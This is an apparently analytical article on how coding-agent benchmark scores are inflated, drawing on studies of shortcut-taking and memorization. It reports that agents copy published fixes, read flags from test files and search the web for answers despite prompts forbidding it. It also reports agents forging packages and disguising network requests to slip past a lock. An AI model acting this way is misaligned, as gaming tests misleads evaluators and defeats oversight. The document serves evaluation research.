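The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. Jain concludes that newer models take these shortcuts much more often, although the gap between standard and strict scores didn't grow in the same way for the GPT models.

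Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with the companies whose models it tested and prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses non-public code. But its own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes it less likely that Cursor designed the test to favor its own model. The gaps also depend on the setup. Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

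The strict harness changed both the history and the network, so the drop doesn't show how much each change contributed. The harness may also have left a shortcut open. In the calendar task, the agent found the fix by requesting the newest release through the package manager, and Cursor's approved list includes package registries. Unless the harness also blocked newer versions of the library, that shortcut would still work.

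### How much a score moves by chance

Agents' results vary between runs, so some tasks will change from pass to fail even if the evaluator closes no shortcuts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified and repeated runs with no changes. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median pair of repeat runs had different outcomes for 13% of them. On the other 447 tasks, one model's repeat runs differed on 6% to 8%, and another's on 13%.

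Losses and gains partly cancel out, so the total score moves less than this. Liu and Han calculate that with 447 tasks, a comparison of two single runs would detect a true difference of about 5 points four times out of five. With 45 tasks, a difference of 13 points would go undetected half the time. Opus 4.8's 14-point drop on 731 tasks is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6's gap of under one point is consistent with no inflation or with a couple of points of it.

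The gaps of 3 or 4 points for several models on SWE-bench Multilingual are harder to interpret individually because that benchmark has only 300 tasks. But all 18 combinations of model and effort setting in Cursor's published table scored lower in the strict harness, and some would have scored higher if the differences were due to chance alone. Closing the shortcuts almost certainly lowered scores throughout the table, although part of the loss could come from blocking legitimate help.

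Chance also affects results on individual tasks. Suppose an agent can fix a certain bug four times out of five without the shortcut. If evaluators close the shortcut and rerun the task once, there is a one-in-five chance that the agent will fail and seem to have needed it. They therefore need several reruns to draw a conclusion about one task.

### Copied solutions that held up

While preparing a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues from Scale AI and Reflection AI tested whether a frontier model needed the solutions it copied. The model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, it still passed 237 of those tasks and failed 114. It therefore needed the copy for about a third of these passes, or slightly fewer if some of the 114 failures were bad luck. Counting all 351 as failures would have removed 237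 passes that the model could earn without GitHub.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, blocks code-hosting sites and hides leftover test files. Dan and colleagues cite its result for one model, in which 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If closing the shortcuts had no effect, chance would produce roughly as many changes in each direction, so the 15 gains suggest that chance explains only a small part of the 186 losses. Without a count of the passes that used a shortcut, though, this result doesn't show what fraction of the shortcuts the model needed.

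A comparison between two generations of a model gives a similar fraction. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations by Fable 5 on 36 of the 49 tasks they compared. Its successor, Fable 5.1, which took far fewer shortcuts, failed 12 of those 36 tasks but only one of the 13 that Fable 5 had passed without a violation. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the same model with shortcuts closed, because the two models differ in other ways and the test conditions weren't identical. The comparison also shows a problem with violation rates, which Luo and colleagues calculate only over passed tasks. If a model stops exploiting a task and then fails it, the task drops out of the calculation.

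These three fractions (about three quarters, two thirds and two thirds of the shortcut passes surviving) all come from SWE-Bench Pro, so they may not carry over to other benchmarks. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests game programming, found the same direction of effect when it compared runs with an open and a sealed network. Four of the five configurations retrieved the original source code when they could, and all four scored higher with the network open.

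The revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, also has fixes for many faulty tasks, and Dan and colleagues run it under what they call a locked protocol. While the agent works, the sandbox can reach only the server that runs the model. The protocol also disables web-search tools that run outside the sandbox, which the network restriction wouldn't block. The commit history in the containers doesn't include the fix. When the agent finishes, the harness copies its patch into a fresh container and grades it there, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.

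To see what the lock prevents, Dan and colleagues also ran Opus 5 with the network open. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Opus 5 looked for existing solutions much less often than Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's test, though the harnesses and tasks were different. Under the locked protocol, Opus 5 still passed 99.4% of the tasks.

Some evaluators close these shortcuts from the start. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup with no network access and no history after the date of the original bug report. This keeps lookup from inflating the score, but evaluators can't tell how much it would have added unless they also run the tasks with the shortcuts open.

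### Forbidding a shortcut instead of removing it

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions alone can stop agents from taking shortcuts. They work at the security company Dreadnode and gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty hacking challenges from Cybench. All the agents had a command line and web-search tools, and web access stayed open throughout. Only the instructions changed:

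- *Baseline*: nothing about cheating.
- *Standard*: solve the challenge legitimately, and don't search the web for the solution or read the flag from the test setup's own files.
- *Severe*: a list of forbidden actions, with a warning that any of them means automatic failure even if the flag is correct.

A model judged each of the 1,518 transcripts, and a program searched them for suspicious patterns such as the name of the competition in a web search. The model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the rest. Kouremetis and colleagues call a pass with any sign of cheating a "cheated pass" and any other pass a clean solve.

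Cheated passes fell from 78 under the baseline to 11 under the severe prompt, but total passes fell only from 210 to 185. The total for the standard prompt, 204, leaves out Grok 4.20, which stopped almost immediately on most tasks. Leaving it out of all three conditions makes the comparison fair:

| Instructions | All passes (21 models) | Clean solves | Cheated passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 205 | 130 | 75 |
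| Standard | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Severe | 181 | 173 | 8 |

With the standard prompt, the models had 45 fewer cheated passes but only one fewer pass in total, because they mostly replaced the cheated passes with clean ones. Opus 4.8 had 19 passes under the baseline, 8 of them clean, and 20 under the standard prompt, all clean. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9.

Counting every cheated pass as a failure understates what a model can do. By that count, Opus 4.8 solved 8 of 23 tasks, but it solved 20 when the prompt told it not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's baseline score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. That figure measures how often GPT-5.4 cheated more than how much its score depended on cheating, since it solved 9 tasks cleanly under the standard prompt.

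Each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 of the 23 tasks by chance. The gains for Opus 4.8 (12 tasks) and GPT-5.4 (7 tasks) are larger than that, but many of the other differences between models aren't. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Dreadnode's blog post about the study, reports that the prompts led four models to cheat more, but the paper treats increases like these as indistinguishable from noise.

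Opus 4.8's result under the severe prompt, 14 clean solves and no cheated passes, is harder to explain. The drop from 20 may be partly bad luck. The prompt could also have discouraged legitimate work, because it forbids reading flag files directly, and a successful attack often ends by reading the flag file on the target server.

### Why one audit found 37% and others found 0.3% and 3.4%

Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of passes (78 of 210) involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues contrast this with two earlier audits of Cybench. They put CAISI's rate at about 0.3% of logs (four undeserved passes). Stein and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464).

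The 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failed runs, while the other two figures are shares of passes. The definitions of cheating also differ. Stein and colleagues counted runs in which the agent solved the task by finding a public walkthrough or overwriting tests. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted agents that looked for the flag in the test setup's files, and they judged web searches by intent, so a pass could count as cheated even if the search found nothing useful. Their agents also had web-search tools and no instruction against using them to find answers, whereas other evaluations may have discouraged this by default.

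The instructions alone made a large difference. The cheated share of passes was 14.7% under the standard prompt and 5.9% under the severe one, much closer to the 3.4%. The models were also different and mostly newer, and nobody has rerun the earlier models in Dreadnode's setup, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining difference comes from the models. None of these percentages estimates inflation, because none measures how many passes the models would have failed without cheating.

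### When closing the web removes legitimate help

Blocking web access can make a score too low, because the agent also loses legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a test setup that blocks web access even though some bug reports link to web pages or images that the agent then can't open. The stated reason is that the risk of a leaked answer outweighs the lost context. That is reasonable for ranking agents, but it means the drop from the score with web access isn't all inflation.

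The effect is much larger for research agents, whose job is to search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tests the agent Tongyi DeepResearch with and without web search. Without search, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 15.4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from 40.6% to 28.5% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA. The study estimates that leaked material inflated scores by at most 4%, so treating the whole 9-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam as inflation would overestimate the problem by more than a factor of two.

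Evaluators can reduce this error by restricting search less. Han and colleagues tried several filters on Perplexity's agents. Turning search off cut Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam to about a third, while blocking only Hugging Face had a modest effect. When they allowed only pages published before the benchmark's release, scores were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search, which suggests that agents gained something from later pages. The date filter relies on the dates Perplexity has recorded for each page, so it may have let some later pages through.

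When a rerun closes a shortcut only partly, leaving an agent to search for something that is no longer there, the agent can score lower than it would with no search tool. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which Fan and colleagues kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. All the models did worse than they had with no tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, without tools but only 8.0% with the altered search tool. It knew many of the answers, but the useless search results led it away from them.

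Cutting off network access to close shortcuts can also break the software. OpenCode, one of the three coding harnesses that Liu and Han tested, downloads a search program when it first needs one, so they had to install the program in advance. They also dropped eight tasks whose graders needed a public web service. Dan and colleagues turn the network back on for grading because 32 of their tasks download something at that stage. Without such precautions, an evaluator would mistake failures caused by broken software for failures caused by losing a shortcut.

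### Other routes to the same answer

If the agent finds a different shortcut, its score on the rerun is still too high and the rerun underestimates inflation. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a security bug. According to the bug description, an old problem, issue 56, had come back. The agent searched the project's history for issue 56 and read the commit it found. A web search would have led to the same fix, so closing only one of the two routes isn't enough.

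That agent did what a careful developer would do with a bug that has reappeared, so the search is hard to ban fairly. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* forbids the git commands that display past commits. Some agents' settings don't allow a complete ban, so the evaluators check those agents' transcripts and mark any successful run that contains one of the commands as a failure. This includes runs where the agent looked at the history, found nothing and fixed the bug itself. The rule biases the results in the same way as counting every cheated pass as a failure.

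When the network is closed, agents sometimes fake what they can't download. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that couldn't get a software package built a counterfeit version or edited the local store of downloaded packages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did one or the other in three tasks. These runs passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the fresh container, because the forged files weren't part of the patch. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model's server, and the lock blocked it. If a rerun had cut the network but graded in the agent's sandbox, the runs with forged files would have passed, making it look as if the agents didn't need the web.

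Dreadnode's agents also switched shortcuts. Kouremetis and colleagues found signs of web cheating in 161 runs under the baseline and 25 under the severe prompt, while the number of runs in which agents searched the test setup for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only under the severe prompt. In seven runs under that prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

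Liu and Han's experience also suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on instructions to keep agents offline. In their early runs, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, compared with 4 of 445 by Claude models. They discarded all results from runs with web access and enforced the offline rule through the network instead of the prompt. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never went online. This 25-point difference doesn't measure how much the agents needed the fix to pass, because those that went online may have faced different tasks.

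Luo and colleagues repair a task in stages to check for substitute routes. They block the route an agent used, replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it now fails, then let agents attempt the task afresh and audit the new passes. In their repair cases, a patch could stop the recorded exploit but leave the same answer available by another path, which the replay would not reveal. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected answer, and the auditors judged every new pass legitimate. Luo and colleagues did this for only three case studies, and a later model might find a route these agents missed.

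### Passes that may rest on memory

An agent that passes with every shortcut closed may have worked out the fix or remembered it. Dan and colleagues point out that the public fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are older than the models they tested, and that the locked protocol stops agents from retrieving a fix but not from recalling one memorized in training. The 237 copied solutions that held up without GitHub could include both remembered and worked-out fixes, as could Opus 5's 99.4%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools, which shows how much a model can answer from memory on a benchmark meant to test web research. To find out whether a coding agent is also relying on memory, an evaluator has to test what the model can reproduce about a task before it sees the files.

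## Testing what models remember from training

In a recall probe, the evaluator gives the model a task's identifier or part of its description, but no files or web access, and checks its answer for details it could only have learned in training.

A model that can recite the fixed function from the calendar library may still solve the task without relying on that memory. An auditor who blames training contamination for an inflated score therefore has to support three claims: the model saw the task or its solution, it can reproduce the solution, and it passed because of what it remembered. Recall probes provide good evidence for the first claim and often for the second, but they rarely support the third.

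### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of a test of what models remembered about its tasks. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. It was given each task's identifier, description, gold patch and hidden tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the instructions, the question and the prefill (the opening words of an answer, which the model then continues). After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information had come out, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 could adapt its next question to what had worked.

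All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concludes that each had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is.

OpenAI published one transcript per model. Gemini received only the identifier of a Django task and a request for the task's text and the patch. It returned a description and a patch with the right file and line numbers. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two patterns that check usernames, so that a username can't end with a line break. The identifier contains only the project's name and a number, so Gemini could hardly have inferred any of this from it.

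When asked about Astropy, an astronomy library, Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old version of Astropy that an agent gets as its workspace. Opus 4.5 clearly knew the code, but an agent could read the same lines by opening the file.

GPT-5.2 was given most of the title of an issue about Django's login code, and it named the file, the function and the new condition, which stops the login if the username or password is missing. It put the condition in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes its answer, which GPT-5.2 labeled as approximate, as the exact gold patch. The gold patch adds the condition after a step that looks for the username under a custom field name, such as email. GPT-5.2 put it before that step, so its version would reject anyone who logs in that way.

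These transcripts are better evidence that the models had seen the tasks than that they passed them from memory. Of the three patches, only Gemini's is complete and correct. But the issue description that Gemini recited includes the new pattern. If that part is accurate, an agent could pass the task by copying the pattern from the issue, without remembering the fix.

### When the questioner knows the answer

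GPT-5 could see the gold patch, so its questions could give away part of the answer. In a mild example from the Astropy transcript, GPT-5 asked where a certain conditional was and what the comment immediately above it said, which told Opus 4.5 that both existed. The question didn't reveal the comment's wording, so it can't explain how Opus 4.5 quoted the comment exactly. But small hints could add up over 15 turns, and a capable model might need only a few to guess a short fix.

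OpenAI checked for this in several ways. The first judge was supposed to count only new information. For each answer labelled "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. Both judges were models, and OpenAI gives no error rate for either.

A better check would be to ask a model the same kind of questions about tasks newer than its training data, since any "strong" answer would then have to come from a leak or a guess. OpenAI did something similar when it ran the probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers to those tasks too, so leaks alone are unlikely to explain the results on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro's fixes are longer and therefore harder to recite or guess in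 full, which could explain part of the difference.

A probe can also miss memorized fixes. A model that can't describe a fix in conversation might still recall it when it can see the surrounding code, as an agent can.

### Memory and unfair tests

The same OpenAI publication includes an audit of the benchmark's tests. It covers 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138:

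- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded particular implementation details. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.
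- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose the tasks because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Flawed tests like these also make memory more valuable, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation`, even if it doesn't remember the patch, can pass a task that another model with an equally good fix will probably fail.

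GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, is about formsets, which let a web page edit several database records at once. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter existed, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the code it was working on might predate it. It decided to add the parameter and noted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. According to OpenAI, the reasoning showed that GPT-5.2 knew the release notes for Django 4.1, which introduced `edit_only`.

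During the run, GPT-5.2 used its knowledge of a detail from Django's later development, which it needed to pass the tests. This is much better evidence for the third claim than any of the probe transcripts. The detail can be found in Django's release notes, so the model could have learned it without memorizing the benchmark.

OpenAI gives the reasoning for only one of the 31 passes, and some of the others may be lucky guesses. OpenAI says some models might think of creating a function called `get_annotation`. If all 31 passes came from memory, they would have added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. Those passes would count as inflation even if GPT-5.2 could have written a working fix for every task, because the grader would have rejected the fixes without the remembered details.

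### How much of the benchmark models recall

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common recall is on SWE-bench Verified, using people instead of a model as questioners. Human experts divided each task description into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model first saw only the task's identifier and a few pieces. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the reference solution and looked for task-specific content that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the description or asked for more concrete details. They sorted the results into four levels:

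- *No valid recall*: nothing specific to the task.
- *File/symbol recall*: the affected files, functions or other named parts of the code.
- *Repair-logic recall*: the main idea of the fix.
- *Patch/test recall*: actual content of the patch, the changed lines or details of the tests.

Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The experts were less likely than GPT-5 to leak the solution because they revealed only parts of the issue, which an agent would receive anyway.

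The 65% probably includes some good guesses. A model that knows Django well could guess from a complaint about usernames which file to look in, even if it had never seen the issue, and guessing gets easier as the experts reveal more of the description. Chen and colleagues didn't report the same test on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often models can answer correctly by guessing. The 18% is harder to explain by guessing, except for very short fixes.

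Recall also didn't guarantee a pass. When Chen and colleagues ran the models as agents on the unmodified benchmark, GPT 5.1 passed 44.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8%. Since both showed recall on more than 65%, each must have failed at least 18% of the tasks despite recalling something about them. Knowing which file to change doesn't help much if the model can't write the change. (Chen and colleagues also rewrote the repositories to remove familiar names, which is a different kind of test.)

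In an earlier test that did have a comparison group, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file for 76% of tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch, models were right only about half the time.

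In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changed and asked the model to write them again. They gave it the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's code also appeared in the reference code. The table shows the best model's result on each test. The file-naming column leaves out issues that mention a file path or import statement.

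| Tasks | Named a correct file (o3) | Overlap with the reference code (Claude Opus 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 47% | 13.9% |

Results were much worse on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that the models remembered individual tasks and didn't just know the projects well. But the groups may differ in difficulty. A file is easier to guess in a small project, and Liang and colleagues don't report the average number of files for the seven outside projects, though they do for the Verified projects and two other benchmarks.

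The 34.9% overlap doesn't measure how much of the fixes Opus 4 remembered either, because a bug fix usually changes only part of a function and the rest may have been public for years. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' code with the buggy version. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was only a few percentage points closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, so most of the overlap is with code that the fix didn't change.

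In their third test, which is closer to the way a model learns from text, Liang and colleagues showed the model the lines just before a change, without the issue, and had it continue the code. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly, however short, in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified. More capable models are also better at predicting ordinary code, so the increase across Claude models doesn't have to come from memory.

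### Similarity to the gold patch

An auditor can also look for signs of memorization after a run by comparing the agent's patch with the gold patch. This takes less work than a probe and examines the patch that passed. But correct patches tend to resemble each other, which makes memorization harder to identify. Liang and colleagues note that any working solution will share some text with the reference.

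How much a match proves depends on how likely it would be without memory:

*odds of memory after a match = odds before × P(match if remembered) / P(match if not remembered)*

Suppose the calendar library's gold patch is a single line that takes the smaller of the requested day and the month's last day, and 60% of programmers who fix the bug unaided would write the same line. If an agent writes that line, the odds that it remembered the patch are multiplied by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the patch also uses an odd name for a helper function that only one programmer in a thousand would choose, matching that name could multiply the odds by up to 1,000. But an agent that copied the function from the library's newest release would also match, so even a very distinctive match doesn't show whether the agent remembered the solution or looked it up.

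Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used this kind of comparison on a benchmark of software work other than bug fixing. Its refactoring tasks ask an agent to reorganize code without changing what it does, and its test-writing tasks ask for new tests. For each pass, they calculated the Jaccard similarity between the lines the agent added (*A*) and the lines the gold patch added (*B*):

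*J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the overlap between agents' patches and the gold patches by dividing the number of lines in both by the number in either. On refactoring, the average overlap was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They argue that a model reproducing gold patches from memory would produce a cluster of results near 1, and conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently.

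The refactoring patches share more of their added lines with the gold patch than the reported third to half. If two patches add the same number of lines and have similarity *J*, they share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of those lines, which is about 68% for a similarity of 0.51 and 52% for 0.35. The averages also can't rule out a few recited patches, with similarity near 1, among many original ones. Still, the high overlap is not strong evidence of memorization. Refactoring mostly moves existing code, and 64% of the tasks specify the interface that the new code must have, so independent solutions will share many lines. The low figures for test writing are unsurprising, since there are many reasonable ways to write tests.

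Raghavendra and colleagues couldn't use similarity alone to rule out that their agents, which had internet access, had looked up solutions, so they also searched the tool calls. Agents had looked for content on GitHub's file server in only 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why patches resemble each other, using 60 old bugs from 13 distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. It compares all 204 passing patches with the original fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the original. Among the 155 others that the analysis software could fully analyse, 90 overlapped only partially, 12 had no structural overlap and 53 were close matches. Of the close matches, 38 were logically equivalent to the original fix, 10 contained part of it and 5 contained all of it.

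Yan and colleagues then read the transcripts of the 53 close matches. Of these, 47 came from six bugs that have few natural fixes, so agents working independently would arrive at similar code. The other six were broader repairs than the original fix. This explains the similarity without memory, but it doesn't rule memory out, because when a bug has one obvious fix, a remembered patch looks the same as one written independently.

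They also checked whether pass rates were related to a bug's age or a project's popularity, since models have probably seen more about old bugs and popular projects. Both correlations were close to zero, at −0.109 with the date of the fix and +0.014 with the project's number of GitHub stars, but a test on only 60 bugs could easily miss a modest effect. Yan and colleagues find no strong evidence of memorization but say that patch overlap can't rule it out entirely. Patch overlap also can't rule out that the agents found the fix online, since they could use the internet for documentation and only an instruction prohibited searching for the fix.

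### Anthropic's memorization screens

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company checks its own published scores for memorization. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorized. It gives weight to copied code and to distinctive comments that match the original, and it discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. This helps avoid flagging obvious fixes as memorized, but it relies on the model's judgment of what is obvious.

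Anthropic removed a problem from every model's score if the screen flagged it for any of them. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The screen works best when a model recites code. If a model remembers only a name such as `edit_only` and writes the rest itself, its patch may look original. The screen could also flag a fix that an agent copied from the web, as Opus 4.8 often did in Cursor's test. Removing that problem would still be reasonable, even though the fix didn't come from training data.

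When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said in a footnote to the announcement that its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 "holds" without those problems. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the headline scores as excluding the flagged problems, but Anthropic doesn't say that in the footnote. A blog post, *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, criticizes Anthropic for reporting 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without saying which problems it had flagged or what the score would be without them.

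The footnote supports a comparison between two of Anthropic's models, but it gives little indication of how inflated either score is, because memory could raise both by a similar amount. It also doesn't help with comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the same benchmark, 5.7 points behind Opus 4.7, which is a difference of about 42 of the 731 tasks. A screen that flags 8% to 15% of problems would remove between 58 and 110. Removing them could shrink or widen the lead, depending on how many of those tasks GPT-5.5 has also memorized, and nobody outside the companies can check without the list of flagged problems.

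## Comparing familiar tasks with new or rewritten ones

A recall probe can show that a model remembers a fix, but not that it passed a task because of that memory. An evaluator can test this by changing the task. In the calendar task, the evaluator could rename the library's files and functions so that nothing looks like the published code, or switch to a bug reported after the model's training data ends. An agent that relied on memory should then score lower. But the score would also fall if the changed task were harder, and the main difficulty in these comparisons is separating the two explanations.

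### Rewriting a repository without changing the bug

Chen and colleagues, who measured recall on SWE-bench Verified, also built a system called SchrodingerRepo that makes the benchmark's tasks look unfamiliar. It makes four changes:

- *Issue text*: a model paraphrases and reorders the bug report and leaves out details that don't matter. A second model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
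- *Names*: the project's own files, classes and functions get new names. The system splits each name into words and replaces every word consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
- *Order within files*: functions and classes appear in a different order, as far as their dependencies allow.
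- *Local code*: a model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, bug included.

A translator does the renaming without altering the files. It changes the names in everything the agent reads and changes them back in every command the agent sends. The last two changes alter files, but only those that the gold patch edits, because rewriting whole projects would cost too much.

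Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests on each reordered or rewritten version and kept it only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. For example, a rewritten calendar library would qualify if it still crashed on 31 January but otherwise worked. For each of the four changes, people also compared 100 random tasks with the originals and confirmed that the bug was the same and that the agent got equivalent information.

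### Lower scores and longer searches

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Fall in points | Average steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51 → 92 |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's score fell the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Among models that attempted all 500 tasks, the largest fall was 11.2 points.

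The new names caused most of the loss. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while reordering the files and rewriting the local code each lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Paraphrasing the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores but lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points.

The agents also had to search much more. For the two models whose steps Chen and colleagues analysed, over 80% of the extra steps went to moving around the project, searching, reading and trying things out, rather than to editing or testing. In one Django task, the bug is that Django overwrites a method even when the user has defined their own version. In the original repository, the agent searched `django/db/models/` for the method and soon found the faulty line. In the rewritten one, where the corresponding folder was `storage_engine/object_models/`, the agent looked through much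 of the project first and took 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

DeepSeek averaged 100 steps on the rewritten tasks, so some of its runs were probably close to the limit of 250 steps per task. Some of the failures may therefore be due to this limit rather than an inability to fix the bug.

### A control with 19 solved tasks

Rewriting can make a question harder for a model that has never seen it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, when the questions were paraphrased. To check for this effect, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. They tested only GPT-5.4-mini, which is older than all 110 tasks, and it passed 19 tasks both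 with and without the changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes don't make bugs harder to fix and that the lower scores on SWE-bench Verified come from the loss of familiar cues.

The control is too small to firmly support the first part of that conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be between four and five tasks. Liu and Han's repeat runs changed the outcome on 6% to 13% of ordinary tasks, which would be 7 to 14 tasks out of 110. Gains and losses of that size can easily leave a net change of three or four tasks, so the rewriting could have made these tasks harder without visibly changing the pass rate.

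Even a larger control of this kind wouldn't show that the models had memorized particular fixes. Renaming Django's classes hides the remembered patch, but it also makes the model's general knowledge of Django less useful, such as where the database code is and what a `QuerySet` does. In the overwritten-method task, the agent saved time by knowing Django's layout, which any experienced Django developer also knows. Most SWE-rebench projects are much less famous, so a model has less general knowledge of them to lose when names change. Chen and colleagues found that the extra searching was greatest in old and widely used projects.

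A better control would apply the same changes to new bugs in Django and the other SWE-bench projects. If scores fell just as much on the new bugs, the drop would come from losing general familiarity, which most evaluators would count as part of the ability they want to measure. If scores fell only on the old bugs, memory of individual fixes would be the more likely cause.

The choice of models also limits the result. Three of the four are small or fast versions, and GPT 5.1 is a year old. A stronger model might recover by searching longer, as DeepSeek did to some extent, or its score might fall further because it had memorized more.

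### Memory that survives rewriting

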